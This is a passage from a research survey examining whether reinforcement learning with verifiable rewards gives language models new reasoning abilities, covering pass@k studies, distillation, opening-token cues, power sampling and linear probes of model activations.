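In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G separately almost without error, but only Gemma learned anything from GRPO. Although Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, the training logs later showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for it to learn.

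Success on whole problems predicted the results better than success on the separate operations. Whether a model solved any test problem within 64 attempts correctly predicted whether it improved in 17 of the 18 cases, and the only exception was Gemma in the fourth row. Whether it could perform both F and G separately correctly predicted only 13. The models in the third row improved even though they almost always failed at G on its own, presumably because they had learned it only as part of a sequence. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the components improves the prediction. Knowing the components still seems to help a model, since models that had learned both operations gained more from the same number of mixed sequences.

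### Learning from rewards and learning from a teacher

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, asked whether distillation helps a student model by teaching it the teacher's way of reasoning or by giving it knowledge it lacked. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a stronger model's solutions, using only training questions that the student had already answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. They expected this to teach it new ways of reasoning but little new mathematics.

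The resulting model behaved much like one trained with RLVR. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model caught up when both had many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model stayed ahead, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the original. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge.

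The evidence for that conclusion is weak. DeepSeek used 800,000 solutions and Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000, so the training differed in amount as well as in the knowledge it contained. On a 30-question test, the gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four questions. The experiment does show that imitating a stronger model isn't enough by itself to raise pass@k at large k.

Kim and colleagues also argue that RLVR improves performance on easier questions while reducing it on the hardest. Of the questions that the original model had solved on 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, 83.3% moved into a higher success band after RLVR. Of those it had solved only one to four times, the trained model never solved 16.7%. Chance could account for most of that loss, because a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of going unsolved in another 256 attempts without any further training.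 The loss after their own distillation was larger, at 7 of 18 questions, and is harder to attribute to chance.

When Kim and colleagues trained the original model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on the RLVR-trained model's correct solutions, it reached 74.2%, close to that model's 74.8%. They infer that RLVR produced good solutions that the original model did not have. But RLVR might instead have made the original model's best solutions more common, and training on a sample of those would have the same effect. Either way, RLVR does more than teach a model to repeat any solution that happened to give the right answer.

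### Verification, backtracking and the capacity to improve

Two models that start with similar scores can improve by very different amounts under the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown. Both began with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

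Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four behaviors in the models' answers:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: working from the target back to the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that contained the behaviors, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as Qwen. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every fine-tuning solution was wrong but still contained the behaviors. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Continued pretraining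 on web mathematics selected for these behaviors also let Llama catch up with Qwen.

The wrong solutions are the most persuasive part of this experiment because they rule out the simplest explanation, that Llama copied correct answers. They also suggest a different starting requirement from Qu's. A model may know all the arithmetic and still improve little because it never tries a second approach within the same answer. Once a model did backtrack, reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviors that helped. In the version of Llama taught all four behaviors, verification and backtracking became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

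These behaviors may not be necessary for all reasoning. Solving Countdown puzzles involves trying many combinations, so backtracking is unusually useful there. Kim and colleagues' models improved at mathematics with RLVR while using fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and their answers did not get noticeably longer.

### How far the results carry over to large models

Outcome rewards work only when some attempts succeed or when the reward distinguishes between failures. This is the finding most likely to transfer to other settings, because it follows from the training algorithm, which doesn't depend on model size, and it held for word problems, puzzles and operations on strings. The specific numbers are much less likely to transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that 1% of pretraining data was enough, but their model had 100 million parameters and they used a narrow set of stories.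 A large model has seen many related tasks and might need far less.

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models. It joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and compared reinforcement learning on these pairs with reinforcement learning on the original problems. On chains of three problems, training on pairs raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Generalization from shorter to longer combinations therefore isn't limited to toy tasks. But these are average scores, so the gains could reflect more reliable use of an ability the models already had.

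Ordinary training is also less favorable to new abilities than these experiments are. Sun and colleagues trained on one family of puzzles for hundreds of steps before the success rate jumped. In a large mixture of problems, a model would train on any one hard family only occasionally, and its few successes might have little effect. Partial credit is easy to give for programs, which have test cases, but harder for mathematical solutions. Real problems also seldom divide into agreed components, so it is difficult to tell which skills a model lacks.

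These differences may explain why large new abilities appear in controlled experiments, while Yang found that newly solved problems added little in released models. The experiments make it likely that RLVR can teach large models new combinations of skills, but they don't measure how often it does. Finding out would require a large model with a known training history. Olmo 3 is a candidate, since researchers could look for a skill in its published pretraining data and then follow it through reinforcement learning.

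## Getting base models to reason by changing a few tokens

Another way to test what RLVR adds is to change a few tokens of the base model's output and let it write the rest. If the changed answers are as accurate as the reasoning model's, the base model could already do most of the reasoning, and it lacked either something small or the ability to reason at the right time. This inference depends on how the researchers choose the tokens, because a token that the reasoning model picks in the middle of a solution may carry a lot of information about the problem, while a fixed word at the start of every answer carries none.

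RLVR leaves most of a base model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged, which is good reason to expect small changes to matter. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR-trained versions of it on the same text. The probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions. Where RLVR did change the probabilities, it mostly shifted them among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

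### Fixing the first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied only the first one or two tokens of each answer. They looked for an opening that helps, which they call a cue, without using an answer key:

1. They listed the 20 openings that the base model was most likely to write, averaged over 100 training problems.
2. For each opening, the model answered 30 problems 16 times each.
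3. They measured how much the answers to each problem agreed, using entropy. It is 0 if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.
4. They picked the opening with the lowest average entropy and used it for every problem and benchmark.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search picked a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". This cue lowered the average entropy from 1.46 to 0.44 bits. For Qwen3-14B, it picked "Alright" and a comma. The table compares each base model with a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning.

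| Model | Benchmark | Base, no cue | Base with cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

This is partly because Olmo often skips the working when it has no cue. More than half of its uncued responses to MATH-500 began with a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct. The most common word after the line break was "Answer". In one problem, 834 students make up two-thirds of a school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the researchers forced the "Answer" opening, the model immediately replied 1002, but when they forced "Okay", it worked through the problem and got the correct total,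 1251.

The cue also lengthened the average response from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the researchers checked whether length alone explained the gain. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as the cued ones, but the model scored lower with them than with no cue. When the researchers cut off all responses at the same number of tokens, the cued model was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Longer responses may contribute to the gain, but they don't fully explain it.

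Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3-14B. They then had one Olmo model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and had the other finish the answer.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
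| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this benchmark, nearly all of the trained Olmo model's advantage came from how it began its answers. But none of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best ones added only 2 to 3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without a cue.

### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

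"Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this is why the word works, Wang and colleagues repeated part of mid-training from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, using 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the data. The first was the original, and the second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on MATH-500.

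| Opening | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, and "Okay" put before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

When asked to factor an algebraic expression, the model trained on the original data followed "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed data continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still mostly used the word to mean a bird or food in ordinary sentences. The effect held when the researchers repeated the renaming over the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The resulting model scored 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay".

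"Okay" still worked after the renaming, probably because it already helped somewhat before mid-training. It stopped working only when the new data associated it with something else. Accuracy without any cue also rose after both edits. The researchers do not fully explain this rise, but it is much too small to account for the change with "Chicken".

The same method worked on instructions. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data raised the score for the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4% to 16.5%. "Think step by step" scored 14.9%.

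These experiments show that a cue works because of the text that followed it in training, regardless of what the word means. They also limit how far the Olmo results generalize to other base models, because the cue may be eliciting behavior that Olmo learned by imitating other models' traces in mid-training. A base model trained without such traces might have much less of this behavior to elicit.

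### What the cue does to the activations

Wang and colleagues also collected 48,496 sets of activations from layer 24 of Olmo-3-7B as it processed training documents of eight kinds, such as reasoning traces, web pages and code. They then took activations from the model's own answers, found the ten most similar sets in the collection, and counted how many came from each kind of document.

In the model trained on the original data, 59% of these neighbors came from reasoning traces when there was no cue, 79% with "Okay" and 36% with "Chicken". After the renaming, the share for "Chicken" was also 79%. So the edit that made "Chicken" an effective cue also made the activations after it more like those from reasoning traces.

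The position of the inserted token also mattered. In the released Olmo model, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, while inserting it at the third paragraph or later lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. Every insertion moved the activations towards those for reasoning traces, but the shift lasted through the next 128 tokens only after the early insertions.

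The activations may resemble those for reasoning traces only because the text is written in the same style, so this comparison doesn't show that they contain more information about the problem. One opening, "Problem", moved the activations towards documents about how to reason, yet only 6.3% of the answers that followed were correct. Two tokens are enough to shift a single model's activations, so if a base model and a reasoning model each process their own answers, their activations may differ because the texts differ rather than because the models do.

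### Borrowing tokens from the reasoning model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested interventions throughout the answer and on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each. To compare interventions, they calculated the share of the improvement that each one recovers:

recovery rate = (accuracy with the intervention − base accuracy) / (trained model's accuracy − base accuracy)

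Their main intervention runs both models at once:

1. Both models read the same prompt and the answer so far, and each computes its most likely next token.
2. If the two tokens differ, the trained model's token goes into the answer.
3. If they are the same, the next token is sampled from the base model in the usual way.
4. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

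The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model alone. This closed 90.5% of the gap between the two models, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
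| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Every answer in the main intervention began with "Alright", because that was always the trained model's most likely first token. That word alone recovered about a third of the gain, and the later tokens taken from the trained model added another 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only 1.5 of those points, so the other 3.7 depended on using the trained model's tokens.

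One AIME problem shows how a token borrowed from the trained model can help the base model. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions, which add up to 118. At that point the base model's most likely token would have started a new section, but the trained model's choice, "Wait", replaced it. The combined models then checked whether the two sets overlap, found that (0, 0) is in both, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check. Alone, it had failed all 16 attempts, while the combination succeeded in 10.

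Zhang and colleagues tested whether a base model improves when fixed rules make it write "Wait" more often. Forcing "Wait" whenever the model started a new section right after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.48%. Forcing it whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens lowered accuracy to 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, so the results show that the word helps only in the right places. These rules were crude, and one that learned when to pause might do better.

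In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens changed ordinary words. Only 2.6% were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re". These counts don't show how much each kind contributed, since one "Wait" may matter more than many rewordings.

### Why the two studies disagree about the opening

Wang and colleagues found that an opening can recover all of the gain, while Zhang and colleagues found that it recovers about a third. The two teams used different benchmarks, models, prompts and token limits.

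| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Benchmark for the main result | MATH-500 | 120 AIME problems |
| Prompt | Plain text | Chat format |
| Limit on answer length | 31,744 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| How the opening was chosen | Search for the best opening | The trained model's usual first word |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. By the recovery-rate formula, Olmo's cue recovers 109% of the gain on MATH-500 but only 49% on AIME 2024, much closer to Qwen3-4B's 35%. Harder problems like AIME's need longer solutions, so a model has more chances to make a mistake after a good start.

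Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B with its cue beat the trained version even on AIME 2024. But that training run used MATH problems, which are mostly easier, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so it may have taught little that AIME requires. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, so their training can be compared directly. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues' version scored 75.4% and Zhang and colleagues' version scored 84.4%. An opening recovers a smaller share of the gain when training has improved the model more.

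The starting scores also differed between prompt formats. With a plain prompt and no cue, Qwen3-4B-Base scored at most 54.9% on MATH-500, and the best cue raised this to 71.5%. In the chat format, it scored 71.1% without a cue, so the format apparently provided most of the improvement that the cue did. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another base model, likewise found that the length and quality of the worked examples in a prompt can change base models' scores substantially. The measured gain from RLVR therefore depends on how well the researchers prompted the base model.

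The effect of the token limits is harder to judge. The limit of 8,192 tokens probably cut off some of the trained model's AIME answers, which averaged 6,504 tokens, but the same limit applied to every condition.

The most likely explanation is that a good opening gets the base model to write out a proper solution, which accounts for most of the gain when the model would otherwise answer badly or immediately. Later decisions account for more of the gain when the model already writes out solutions, the problems are hard and the training was effective. Searching for openings in the chat format on AIME would test this directly, but neither team did so.

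### Why few tokens can carry a lot of knowledge

The opening cue is much stronger evidence than the 4% figure that the ability was already in the base model. Choosing one opening out of 20 provides at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, and the same opening is used for every problem. The 4% figure still means about 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and the trained model chose each one after processing everything written so far. Because these choices depend on the problem, they can carry far more information.

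The base model's uncertainty indicates where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple measurements, such as how evenly the base model's probabilities were spread. Given one of the 10% of positions where the base and trained models differed most and one other position, the classifier correctly distinguished them about 97% of the time. It could not predict which token to write there, and none of the methods that used the base model alone came close to matching the trained model's choices.

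Changing a few tokens can also ruin a good answer. *Sparse but Critical* inserted a few of the base model's token choices while the trained model was writing its answers, and accuracy fell to the base model's level. The number of changed tokens therefore measures how concentrated the difference between two models is, not how much one of them had to learn.

The base model wrote the 96% of the text that wasn't borrowed, so it can carry out most of the steps. It lacked the ability to choose well at certain points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they did not test this.

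### Letting the base model's own probabilities choose

If RLVR only made a base model's likeliest solutions more frequent, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x, power sampling aims to draw answers with probability proportional to

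p(x)^α

with α set to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has one possible continuation, which gives a whole answer with probability 0.4. B has two, which each give a whole answer with probability 0.3. The probability of B as the first token is therefore 0.6, and lowering the temperature to 1/4 raises it to 0.84. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. This gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so A is chosen 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favor a less likely first token that leads to a more likely complete answer.

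Computing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du's method approximates it by generating the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, regenerates the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on a comparison of the two versions' probabilities. It repeats this ten times per block. On MATH-500, the method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

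| Test | Model | Ordinary sampling | Lower temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Karan and Du, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | not reported | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | not reported | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
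| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | not reported | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

In the first row, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone recovers 67%. Zhang and colleagues were already sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which helps explain why power sampling added only about two points in their MATH-500 test. The reinforcement learning in the HumanEval comparison used only mathematics problems, so power sampling's win over it on programming is less impressive than it looks. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster version that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons, none of which used AIME.

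Power sampling improved AIME scores only on the 2025 exam, where always taking the most likely next token did about as well, at 13.3%. It also made the long answers worse. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is often very probable, so a method that favors probable text may select it.

The test may be somewhat unfair to power sampling. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, which makes each block 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewriting steps, but Zhang and colleagues kept the number of steps at ten. More steps might improve the AIME results.

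Even a perfect sampler would favor the answers that are most probable under the base model, whereas RLVR favors answers that a checker accepts. These tend to be the same answers on problems the base model often solves. But on AIME, where the base model is wrong about nine times out of ten, its most probable answer is often a mistake.

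## What internal states encode about the reasoning, and what would show that they encode more

Repeated sampling and token swaps test what a model can write. To learn about the activations behind the text, researchers train probes on them and compare the scores. If the reasoning model scores higher, it is tempting to conclude that it has a "richer" representation of its reasoning, but "richer" can mean at least three things. Suppose a model has just written a wrong intermediate result:

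- More information is readable. A probe can detect the mistake from the reasoning model's activations but not from the base model's.
- The information is better organized. Both models' activations distinguish right results from wrong ones, but a simple probe can do it only in the reasoning model.
- The model uses more of the information. The same probe works equally well on both models, but only the reasoning model goes on to correct the mistake.

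In practice, "more information" in a model's activations means that a small probe can read more from them, because the model has already done some of the computation. The model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so they can't contain anything about the problem that those two don't already determine. For example, the digits alone determine whether 17 × 24 = 398 is correct, and a large enough probe could do the multiplication itself from activations that only recorded the digits.

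### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. If h contained only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be 0.82.

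Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such probes to predict whether a solution ends in a wrong answer:

1. A model solved 100 problems from MATH-500, and the researchers labeled each solution right or wrong.
2. They saved the activations at the last token of each solution, at several layers.
3. They adjusted w and b to make p high for wrong solutions and low for right ones. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.
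4. They kept the layer whose probe did best on solutions left out of its training, then tested that probe on 200 other problems.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when most cases have the same label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether the reasoning model QwQ-32B's intermediate answers on GSM8K were correct. The probe was 83% accurate but detected almost none of the wrong answers, because it labeled nearly every answer correct. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

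### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can score high by learning the task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this risk using probes that identify each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

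| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate on the real tags but could memorize almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The same reversal could happen between a base model and a reasoning model.

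A weakness of control tasks is that they assume only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74.5% on them. By that measure it would be the least selective method, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

When probing reasoning, the control has to match whatever shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation copied from a chain of thought would help a model reach the right answer. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing an activation's position. The researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls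 by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers can't easily rule out that a probe computes the answer itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even when the model wrote a wrong answer. The model may have represented the right sum and failed to write it, or the probes may have read the two numbers and learned to add them. The paper leaves both explanations open.

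### Probes that read the text

A probe may also pick up properties that anyone could see in the text itself. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, but that differences in task format fully explained the result.

The usual check is to train a classifier on the text alone. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, did this for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Their text classifier used only 11 features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. It predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. Both gaps are smaller than 0.05,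 and Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that an advantage below that would not count as evidence that the probe used information from the activations.

Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap. From the first step of solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, their probe scored 0.79 and their text classifier scored 0.59. The two results may be compatible, because a first step contains little text that could reveal a mistake. But Yuan and colleagues' text classifier was also simpler, a linear model that used only word frequencies. When Subhnil and colleagues tried a linear model on their 11 features, it did worse than their main text classifier, so a weak baseline can exaggerate what the activations add.

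Even a probe that beats a text baseline may be predicting the next word rather than a decision about the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles in which the model considers several named candidates. They took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only solutions that ended correctly and had not mentioned the right answer by that point. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the final answer.

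| Model | Next candidate named | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes recovered information about what the model was about to write, but almost nothing about its final answer. When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. This makes it less likely that the probe was too weak, although the model's own signal might take a different form from the artificial one.

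### Information that the model has but may not use

Subhnil and colleagues also found that the way a probe is trained can determine what it appears to show. They compared wrong solutions in which one step made success nearly impossible with wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point. One probe rated the first kind as more likely to be correct 76% of the time, while another, given the same activations, did so only 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and several other training choices. A pattern that depends on these choices is unlikely to show how the model uses the information.

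To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. Yuan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Removing the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Mixing in activations from a correct solution usually made answers worse, and an equal mix reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Using the probe to choose among several solutions worked less well than taking the most common answer, and using it to decide when the model should try again didn't help. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them.

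That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which leaves open whether the model uses the signal. Choosing among finished solutions tests whether the probe is useful to an outside program, not whether the model uses the signal. An intervention that reduces accuracy to zero has probably disrupted much more than that signal.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) provides clearer evidence that a model uses the information its internal states encode. The researchers trained a model on one task and looked for the parts that let it check its own answers. Switching off as few as three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, disabled the checking. They found similar components in the base model and in a DeepSeek-R1 model. This suggests that training built on existing components, although the base model may not use them in the same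 way.

### What a convincing comparison would require

A claim that a reasoning model represents its reasoning more richly than its base model should pass five tests:

1. Both models read identical text.
2. The probes have equal capacity and the same amount of training data.
3. The result beats a baseline that reads only the text.
4. The result holds for new problems, preferably from other datasets.
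5. Changing the encoded information changes the model's answer.

The last test is needed only to claim that the model uses the information. Researchers can also compare simple and complex probes to find out whether the models differ in how they organize the information. If the base model scores lower than the reasoning model only with a linear probe, it has the information in a less accessible form.

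Giving the base and reasoning models identical text matters most, because they write so differently. The cue experiments on Olmo showed that two opening tokens can shift a single model's activations. The following numbers are invented to show what the test can reveal. The probe predicts whether an intermediate result is right.

| Text that the models read | Probe accuracy, reasoning model | Probe accuracy, base model |
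|---|---|---|
| Each model's own text | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The reasoning model's text for both | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The models differ by 0.15 when each is given its own text, but by only 0.02 when both are given the reasoning model's text. The text therefore accounts for 0.13 of the original difference, perhaps because the reasoning model's text has clearer intermediate results or checks them more often. A complete test would also give both models the base model's text, since either model may process unfamiliar writing less well.

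### Whether reasoning models encode correctness better

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct claim that reasoning training improves how well a model internally represents whether its answers are correct. They split reasoning traces at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used another language model to judge the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the activations at the end of the part. For DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, but only 0.67 on logic questions. A probe trained on GSM8K also worked on MATH, with an AUROC of 0.80, but scored only 0.56 on the logic questions, close to chance.

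The same method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may have strengthened the ability to verify answers. But the two probes read different text, because each model wrote its own solutions. The chat model wrote one short solution per problem, while the reasoning model often reached an answer several times. When it reaches the same answer three times, the repetition in the text is itself a clue that the answer is right. DeepSeek also didn't use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base for the distilled model.

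The study gives better evidence that the reasoning model doesn't fully use what a probe can read. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85% reduced the number of tokens it wrote by about 24% and lowered its accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without early stopping, the model kept working after its activations indicated that the answer was probably right.

Yuan and colleagues' probe also scored higher for a reasoning model, with 0.852 for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model and 0.737 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference may not come from reasoning training. Ordinary models differed from each other by more than that, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.956 and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 0.724. The probe may also have been detecting hard problems instead of mistakes. On 14 problems that the distilled model got right on some attempts and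 wrong on others, the probe did not give the wrong attempts significantly higher error scores, although 14 problems are too few to settle this.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models before they wrote anything, so differences in generated text could not affect the comparison. The models received the same problems, apart from differences in chat format, and were scored on how well linear probes ranked the problems by difficulty, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B scored 0.884 and the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 0.880. On programming problems, the distilled Llama scored 0.798 and the ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 0.812. On school-level word problems, the same two Llama models scored 0.564 and 0.580. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they give no sign that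 reasoning models represent difficulty better, though a reasoning model could still keep better track of its own solution.

Lugoloobi and Russell also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through GRPO training. As the model's test accuracy rose, their probe got better at ranking problems by how hard people found them. This suggests that RLVR can make some information easier to read from a model's internal states. Bangera and Gupta found no such improvement for planted mistakes in OLMo-2-1B, so the effect may depend on the kind of information or on how much the training changes the model. Lugoloobi and Russell's result doesn't show that a better representation of difficulty made the model more accurate, because two measures that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

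### Answers that probes can read early

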